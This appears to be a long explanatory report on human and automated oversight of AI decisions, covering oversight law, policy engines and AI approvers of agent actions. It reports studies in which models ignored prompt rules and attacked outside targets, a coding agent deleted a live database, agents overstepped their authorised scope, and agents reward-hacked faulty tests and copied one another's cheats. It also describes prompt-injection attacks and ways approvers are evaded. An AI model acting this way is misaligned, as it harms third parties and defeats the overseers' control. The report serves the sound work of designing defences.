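A bank's decision is still solely automated if an officer just sees "412" and clicks "refuse". It is no longer solely automated if the officer opens the file, notices that the debtor's date of birth differs from the applicant's, and has the power to approve the loan. But if the bank's officers still refuse nearly everyone who scores below 450, the agency's score may itself still count as a decision.

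If Ana lives in Leeds, the bank needs no exception as long as it uses no sensitive data and doesn't rely on recognised legitimate interests. It can refuse her at once, provided it tells her about the automated decision and lets her reach a person and contest the decision. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and does not bind British courts, so the status of the agency's score is less certain.

The two laws differ less in practice than the words "prohibit" and "permit" suggest. If the Lisbon bank can use the contract exception, a person looks at Ana's file only if she asks, just as in Leeds. Reviewing refusals only on request corrects far fewer errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong refusals she checks. She corrects 40 if she checks every refusal before it takes effect, but eight if only one in five wrongly refused applicants asks for a review.

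### Oversight by design, and two people for a face match

The EU's AI Act will add duties for credit scoring, which is on its high-risk list along with uses in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The maker would breach its duty if the system gave reviewers no way to overrule a credit score, and the organisation would breach its own if a manager forbade them to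 do so.

Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. A bank could comply with it and still refuse Ana automatically, and Article 22 would then determine whether the refusal was lawful.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in street-camera footage against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

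This law requires separation of duties, and its value depends on how well the two people check. If each independently stops 80% of false matches, 4% (0.2²) get through. If each stops only 13.6%, the rate at which paid testers caught a dangerous command in Anthropic's coding study, about 75% get through. Two people looking at the same blurred image will also tend to make the same mistake, so even more false matches could get through.

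These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, according to the National Law Review. The amendment, known as the "AI omnibus", is separate from the unfinished package that would amend the GDPR.

### Denials of medical care

California's SB 1120 is stricter than the other three laws but covers much less. When a health insurer uses AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary, the tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues may determine medical necessity.

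Patients don't have to ask for this review. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances, so a doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the records breaks the law, whatever their qualifications. ETO AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) also requires the insurer to decide within 72 hours if delay would endanger the patient's life or health. The statute sets no minimum time per case, and a clinician with a long queue may be tempted to trust the software.

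### Does requiring a person make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that such requirements can do harm. People mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to the algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Having a reviewer then makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the officials and vendors who chose it shift the blame to the reviewer.

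An experiment on lending and hiring supports the first part of this argument. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory model as from one built to be fair. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Ana's reviewer works for the bank and may also put its interests first.

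Some reviewers do improve on the algorithm's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them made worse decisions than it would have, but the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. The better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, which supports the Dutch guidance on looking beyond the algorithm's inputs. The differences between judges also mean that an organisation can't assume a reviewer is effective without measuring their performance.

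Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show that its planned oversight is effective, before the public approves it. EU law partly requires such evidence. Under the GDPR, organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance, and Uber lost a case in Amsterdam because it couldn't show that its reviews were real. But the court ruled only after drivers had lost their accounts, and it didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

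None of the four laws sets a minimum share of the model's mistakes that reviewers must catch, so a company can employ qualified reviewers, give them full authority and still miss most of the mistakes. Green's objection therefore still applies to all four. An organisation can test whether it applies to its own system by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue before launch and counting how many they catch. If they miss most of the errors, the organisation should not use the model to make the decision, because a reviewer's approval would add little protection for the person affected.

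## Enforcing fixed rules outside the model

No law requires a person to approve most of an agent's actions, and a shop can rely on a fixed rule wherever someone can write one. The shop could write "Never refund more than £500" in the agent's prompt (the model's written instructions), or build the limit into the software that makes the payments. The software limit prevents a larger refund, which the prompt only makes less likely.

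### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enforcement

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected people and organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

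Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in simulation. They added information to the summary of the model's work from just before the attack, then let the model continue with simulated tools. The additions suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked just as often as before, and with 16 additions it still attacked in every replay.

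The researchers then added a section to the summary with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK". This greatly reduced attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Companies normally put their rules in the system prompt, where the instruction might have worked better. But nobody can tell from an instruction's wording how often a model will ignore it.

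Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would do harm. The result depended partly on the question, and three models showed a clear gap between answer and action when the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person. A company therefore can't check whether a model will follow a rule in its prompt by asking whether it understands the rule. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it was more likely to recognise that it might be in a safety test, so a clean test run is weaker evidence than it looks. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

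Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database after being clearly told not to change anything. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete data, the agent could not have deleted the database even if it ignored its instructions.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared prompt instructions with rules enforced outside the model, using GPT-4.1-mini for both. The agent had to summarise a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent leaked the files in all five trials. With rules outside the model, it leaked nothing and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of a small, old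 model are weak evidence of how often current models would leak, but they show that the rules worked on a model that ignored its prompt.

Prompts are still worth writing. The same team also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in office, banking and travel tasks. Repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1% of runs and raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.0% to 83.7%.

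### How a policy engine decides

A *policy engine* is software outside the model that checks each tool call against fixed rules. It carries out the "decide" stage of the scheme by Bhattarai and Vu, who describe its parts formally. There is a finite set of action types, a data type for each detail the model fills in, a set of policy conditions, and an authorisation function σ (sigma):

**σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny**

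The shop's list might contain three actions: look up an order, draft a reply, and refund an amount on an order. The data types require the amount to be a positive sum of money, so the engine rejects an amount such as "everything this customer ever paid" before it checks any policy. The context is the facts the engine fetches itself, such as who is logged in, what the order cost, and how much the shop has already refunded.

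The engine can do this only if the actions are narrow. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, contrast a tool that sends a stated amount to a stated recipient with one that runs any Python program. Software can check the first by comparing two values, but checking the second would require working out what an arbitrary program will do. A shop that gives its agent the second tool for convenience loses most of the benefit of a policy engine.

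The agent also shouldn't hold the credential for the payment system. FORGE, the engine that Palumbo and colleagues built, can add the credential to a web request after approving it. This protects against gaps in coverage, because FORGE checks only the calls that pass through points its developers have chosen, and a program that opens its own network connection can avoid the check. If the payment service accepts only requests that carry the engine's credential, it will reject that program's requests.

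The engine rarely adds enough delay to justify leaving it out. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, while a model takes seconds to write a reply.

### What the guarantee covers

Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that no model output can cause a forbidden action, and they count any action missing from the list as forbidden. The theorem assumes that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action.

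The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the hard part is making them true. Palumbo and colleagues say that every relevant action must pass through their engine before taking effect, and that the facts the engine receives must be accurate, which is why the delivery date has to come from the courier's record. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy or switch off the engine.

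Even when every assumption holds, an allowed action can be a mistake. For example, a customer who recently ordered a kettle and a toaster may complain about the kettle, and the agent may refund the toaster instead. The toaster order belongs to that customer, is recent enough and cost less than the limit, so σ returns "allow". Bhattarai and Vu therefore claim only *authorisation security* for their design, not overall safety.

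### One refund policy and the hole in it

Suppose the shop also sells washing machines and wants the agent to pay refunds of up to £500. The engine reads this policy from top to bottom and stops at the first line that applies:

```
REFUND(order, amount)
  deny      if the order is not the logged-in customer's
  deny      if amount + earlier refunds on this order > price paid
  deny      if the courier delivered it more than 30 days ago
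  escalate  if amount > £500
  allow     otherwise
```

"Escalate" means that the engine holds the payment until a supervisor approves it.

The policy limits each refund but not their total. If thirty claims for £450 arrive on thirty different orders, every one passes, and the shop pays out 30 × £450 = £13,500, or 27 times the limit. A gang of fraudsters could cause this, and so could an agent that misreads a new returns form. The remedy is a cumulative limit, for which the engine keeps running totals. Two more lines go above "allow":

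```
  escalate  if this customer's refunds in the past 30 days + amount > £1,000
  escalate  if the agent's refunds in the past 24 hours + amount > £2,000
```

The agent now can't pay out more than £2,000 in any 24 hours without a supervisor's consent, however many claims arrive. It can pay four refunds of £450, which come to £1,800, but a fifth would bring the total to £2,250, so that claim goes to a supervisor. Brokers' trading limits are based on the same idea.

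The customer limit restrains a dishonest person with one account, but only the agent-wide limit restrains someone with thirty. If a fraudster uses up the agent's £2,000 by nine in the morning, however, supervisors have to handle most of the day's honest claims. And £2,000 a day is still £60,000 over 30 days, so the shop also needs a monthly limit or someone who looks at the totals.

The policy counts back 24 hours from each request because a limit per calendar day would let the agent pay £2,000 just before midnight and another £2,000 just after. Requests that arrive together are harder to handle. If the total stands at £1,350 and two claims for £450 come in at the same moment, each check may calculate a new total of £1,800, which is within the limit, and approve the payment. The shop then pays both claims, bringing the total to £2,250. To prevent this, the engine has to check the total and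 reserve the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

### Rules about where data came from

A running total is a simple kind of history. Other rules need to know what the agent has read, because the same email may be harmless after one document and a leak after another. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its policies are in Datalog, a language designed for querying databases. One of them amounts to this:

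```
deny an action if
  it sends something outside the company, and
  untrusted material influenced it, and
  it carries sensitive data
```

The labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" spread along the links. If an agent reads a supplier's document and then an internal payroll file, its next email inherits both labels, and the engine blocks it if the recipient is outside the company. The engine would allow the email if the agent had read only the supplier's document. Palumbo and colleagues also used such rules to stop a coding agent from publishing its work until security scans had covered every recent edit.

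Nobody can tell which words in a model's context influenced its output, so FORGE links each output to all of them as a precaution. Under a rule that uses only these broad labels, one untrusted page can block much legitimate work later in the session. A finer rule checks whether the user requested the action and where each detail came from. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, both kinds of rule kept successful attacks below 1%, but agents completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under the broad rule and 62.5% under the finer one.

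### Checking the rules, and writing them for each task

Someone has to write all these rules and notice the gaps between them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model draft the rules and a mathematical solver check them before anyone puts them into use. Their system reduces each tool call to a short record of facts, each with only a few possible values. The facts include whether the task permits this tool, where an argument came from and whether an approval is still outstanding. For every security requirement, the solver then looks for a record *r* and a verdict *v* such that

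∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Requirement(r, v).

In words, it searches for a possible situation in which the rules give a verdict that the requirement forbids. If it finds one, the rules have a loophole and are revised. If none exists, the rules meet the requirement in every situation the records can describe, which no set of test cases could establish.

The proof doesn't cover requirements that nobody thought of. It also assumes the records are correct, but a model fills in some of them while the agent is working, such as whether an email address came from untrusted text. ActGov limits that model to a fixed set of answers and doesn't let it make the final decision, but an attacker who tricks the model can still change the records that the rule checks.

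A general-purpose assistant raises a different problem, because its owner can't say in advance what it should be allowed to do. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. The assistant needs it when a user writes "refund the person who sent me money last week", but sending money during a request to summarise an inbox would be theft. Their system, Sapien, has a model write a new policy for each task. That model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an outsider has no chance to influence it.

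For the refund request, the policy would require the agent to list the recent transactions first. The agent could then send money only to someone who appears in that list as a sender, and only in an amount from the list. Ordinary software enforces these rules. Sapien has a second model judge some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but that model's answer can only narrow what the fixed conditions allow.

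### Security gained and tasks lost

The three teams tested their systems on several benchmarks besides AgentDojo. τ²-Bench simulates customer service at an airline and a shop. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent must follow some instructions from third parties and ignore others. Toolathlon has long tasks spread over 32 applications. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the system to the result with it.

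| System | Benchmark | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | AgentDojo, one model | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE | τ²-Bench airline, three models | Not tested | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| FORGE | τ²-Bench retail, three models | Not tested | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, four models | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65.3–87.8% → 61.2–75.5% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn, four models | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% → 43.3–66.7% |
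| Sapien | AgentDojo, four models | 100% → 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, one model | 100% → 35.4% | Within 4% of the result without it |

The attack figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tests differed. The FORGE and ActGov researchers counted how many attacks succeeded against models that could resist many of them unaided. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This much harsher test explains why their starting figure is 100%.

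Most of the Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, so a plain list of permitted tools blocked only 32.4% of them. Sapien's more detailed rules blocked 64.6%. But Toolathlon tasks took longer with Sapien, averaging 679 seconds compared with 548 without any policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took up most of the running time.

FORGE's rules stopped the agent from completing a fifth of its tasks on AgentDojo but helped it on the airline tasks. The airline rules restated the company's own policy, so any action the engine blocked would probably have made the task fail anyway. The engine also told the agent why it had refused. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where the engine blocked something, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. Not every model improved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On AgentDojo, the rules had to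 determine what each user had asked for, and they were often too strict.

ActGov's results also depend on the job its rules were written for. Its main results come from rules that its developers refined over ten rounds on similar tasks and reviewed by hand. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules they had built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but one model's completion rate fell to 10%, compared with 60% under rules built for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no rules. A company that buys a ready-made policy can therefore expect it to block a lot of ordinary work until someone adapts it.

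Bhattarai and Vu proposed that a good engine should reduce task success by less than 10%. ActGov met that target with some models, but FORGE missed it by a wide margin on AgentDojo. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, FORGE's AgentDojo results would mean 0.13 fewer successful attacks and 212 more unfinished tasks, or about 1,600 more unfinished tasks for each attack prevented. If a clerk can finish a task for £2, the rules save money only if a successful attack costs more than about £3,200.

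That calculation supports reserving strict rules for the few actions that can do expensive damage, and not applying them to order look-ups. But it probably understates the rules' value, because attackers return to a system after succeeding once.

### How much a rule can say

Researchers disagree about how far fixed rules can go. Bhattarai and Vu argue that they are necessary because every useful system restricts its agent somehow, and restrictions that exist only inside a model fail under attack. They accept that no program can determine, for every possible series of actions, whether it is safe, but argue that an engine only has to enforce the rules people have specified. Tiffany and colleagues object that nobody can specify those rules in advance for a general-purpose assistant. Palumbo and colleagues do not let a model write the policy for each task, because nothing guarantees that the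 model has understood what the user wants.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the agent's job is known. A refund agent has one job, so the shop can write its policy once and test it, without involving the model. A personal assistant has no fixed job, so its owner has to choose between a model-written policy that is sometimes wrong and a fixed policy that is either too loose or too strict.

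Vague policies cause trouble in both settings. FORGE can use a model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but the model may drop a clause or invent one, so FORGE's developers check that the rules cover every requirement and add none. Even an accurately translated rule can depend on unverified information. One airline rule depends on the reason for cancelling that the customer gives in the chat, so a customer who lies may still get the exemption.

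Sapien's failures show that a policy can be too strict and too loose at once. One check looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed it as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, the agent found an acceptable alternative after only 17 of 54 blocked calls. More precise rules would not have stopped over 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies left open on each benchmark, because those attacks depended on meaning, such as whether the contents of a file were true.

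Baracaldo sorts policies by how precisely they can be defined, and mechanisms by how firmly they enforce those policies. A hard mechanism is deterministic, while a soft one relies on a model and can fail. The table applies her scheme to some of her examples.

| Policy | Definition | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read or delete a database | Precise | Access control in software |
| No words from a forbidden list | Precise | Text matching |
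| No social security numbers in replies | Precise | Pattern matching, with a softer check behind it |
| No hateful speech | Vague | A model that classifies text |
| No flattery of the user | Vague | Changes to the model's behaviour, without a guarantee |

It is a mistake to enforce a precise policy with a soft mechanism, as happened in the case of the deleted database. Baracaldo sometimes counts too many policies as precise. For example, she assigns the removal of people's names to pattern matching, but names have no fixed format, so a pattern will miss many of them. Laws such as the GDPR fall outside the scheme until someone breaks them down into specific requirements, and a phrase like "meaningful human involvement" may never become a condition that software can check.

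A company can often enforce part of a vague policy with a fixed rule. The shop might want to give a goodwill credit to customers who have had a bad experience. No rule can define a bad experience, so the model decides who gets the credit. The engine limits the credit to £20 per customer per quarter, which caps the cost of the model's choices but doesn't make them fair.

Policies can also conflict. Baracaldo describes an agent that must not send emails but must contact someone if a user is at risk of self-harm. In FORGE a denial overrides a permission, so if both rules applied, nobody would receive the message. Hospitals handle a similar conflict with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the records of a patient normally under another doctor's care. An engine can enforce such an exception as strictly as any other rule if someone has written it before the emergency.

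## Choosing who or what approves

A £600 refund that the policy engine escalates needs approval from a person, a second model or a mechanical check, such as a software test or a proof checker.

| | Person | Second model | Mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | Almost anything, including facts outside the company's records | Anything someone can describe in words | Only a property that someone has stated exactly |
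| Typical failure | Approves out of habit | Misreads what the user allowed, or shares the proposer's blind spots | Accepts bad work that has the stated property |
| Effect of high volume | Attention falls | Little or none | None |
| Best suited to | Rare, costly actions | Frequent actions that no exact rule covers | Code, calculations and records |

Where no mechanical check is possible, a second model can decide whether to approve the frequent actions, so that people have few enough requests to read each one carefully.

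### Four conditions for independence

An approver needs *a separate identity*. If the agent can log in to the approver's account, it can approve its own requests. If the approver is a model, it also needs its own conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness, either in a fresh conversation or straight after the model appeared to have taken the action. Models tended to rate the same action as safer when it looked like their own. In one coding test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed planted instructions when the code appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own previous step.

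Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias comes mainly from the layout of the conversation. The bias was also weaker for actions that another model or a person had written. A company that tests a self-checking agent on ready-made examples will therefore tend to overestimate how well the agent checks its own work.

*Separate information* means that the approver sees facts the proposer didn't select or write. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to deploy a project by running a specific tool. The automatic approver in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. But the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. The paper's own approver blocked the command after receiving a short report of its effects in a trial run, which took place in an isolated copy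 of the system. In another case, the report showed that a requested database update would also delete three tables. The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command.

The approver also needs different failure modes from the AI being checked. A supervisor who phones the courier can catch a false delivery date in the order record, but models that all rely on that record would accept it, however many there are.

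Finally, *the proposer must have no power over the approver*. The agent must not be able to edit the approver's instructions, argue with it or repeat a request until it approves. If an approver blocks a bad action 89% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that can try five times has a 1 − 0.89^5, or about 44%, chance of getting one through. Claude Code therefore stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker that sends a doubtful action back for revision at most twice, then lets the next version run unchecked. That may help an agent finish its tasks, but it is unsuitable for approving large refunds. A human approver can lack independence too, for instance when a clerk who approves refunds reports to a manager with a target for how many the agent completes.

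### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and a model as approvers, using the classifier behind *auto mode*, the automatic approver in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

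The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

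If the two approvers' errors were independent, the testers would have caught the same 13.6% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed:

116 × 143 / 1,053 ≈ 16.

They caught six. If each command is treated as a separate trial, a number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that got past auto mode were therefore also harder than average for people to catch, perhaps because they looked more like routine work.

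Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have stopped about 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they rarely blocked anything, and only slightly because their errors overlapped with auto mode's.

The setting was artificial, and the testers had no code to lose. An engineer guarding a live database might read more carefully, although the testers had the advantage of knowing they were being watched. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The commands were all clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't cover commands that are harmful only because the user never authorised them. Anthropic also didn't report false alarms, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

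Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, and a model graded the harm.

In a commissioned test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That result is weaker evidence about the approver than it seems, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%.

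### How auto mode decides, and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks only some of an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning and explanations so that a persuasive argument can't influence the decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, since planted instructions usually arrive through them. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them.

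The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show the benefits and drawbacks of the slower stage.

| | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
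| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting shared code branches after a vague request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

Across 10,000 harmless calls, the slower stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40. If the agent also attempted ten overeager actions, the slower stage would raise the expected number of misses from 0.7 to 1.7. That is a good trade-off for everyday coding, where a false alarm wastes time and most mistakes can be fixed. For actions that nobody can undo, a company that builds its own approver could skip the slower stage and send everything the filter flags to a person.

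In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found far more misses on deliberately ambiguous tasks in an outside stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They attribute the difference to the different workload.

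In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of such misses. They tested the approvers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on requests, some of them deliberately vague. The three approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's files too. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

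The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. On the same 132 actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with this statement, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The statements were complete because they came from the answer key, but a busy user's instructions often won't be. Even so, a shop can tell its agent which orders, dates and amounts a batch of refunds covers, and this costs much less than a better approver.

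Using a stronger model did not reliably solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the approver in Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 authorised actions.

Withholding tool results can also keep the classifier from recognizing out-of-scope actions. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues measured this problem with a common checking procedure and several models. Even with the scope stated, approvers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them.

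The coding company Cursor lets its approver open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Opening files also exposes the approver to any instructions an attacker has planted in them. The approver blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but the paper doesn't report what share of dangerous actions it misses, so the figure doesn't show how much protection it provides. A trusted program that looks up the job's owner and passes only that fact to the approver would inform the decision with much less exposure to planted instructions.

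Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. This advice seems to conflict with the testers' 13.6% catch rate. It makes sense if, unlike in the study's task, the reviewer knows the system and has only a few requests to check and enough time to check them. Claude Code's users already reject whole plans far more often than single commands.

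### Why a second model may miss the same things

Two approvers can make the same mistake, like two people confirming a match from the same blurred image. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the approvers have miss rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* (rho), then

**share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).**

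The researchers tested 15 models on factual claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. One method of reading answers from a model's internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table shows what these correlations would mean for two hypothetical approvers.

| Miss rates | Correlation | Share both miss |
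|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% and 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Halving one approver's miss rate helps more here than choosing a model from another family. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second method of reading the models, mixing families raised shared errors from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company should compare approvers' catch rates on its own cases before it considers who made them.

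Better models do not remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models also tended to grade weaker models too highly, especially those from the same provider. As an agent and its approver improve, the agent's remaining mistakes may therefore become harder for the approver to catch.

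Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, a panel of any size could be worth at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. If the votes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. These questions often divide people too, so the exact figures won't apply to approving refunds. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, also found a limit of about 2.6 votes from 21 set-ups. But its panel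 beat every individual member, so a panel can still be worth having.

A different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that only choose from fixed answers, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. Using different evidence, such as the courier's record, is more likely to make the approval independent.

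### When agents work in teams

Agents that share work can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

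The software that marked those cheats "accepted" was a mechanical approver that passed any program satisfying the visible tests. A mistake in such a check can do more harm than letting one bad submission through, because other agents treat the acceptance as permission to copy it. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

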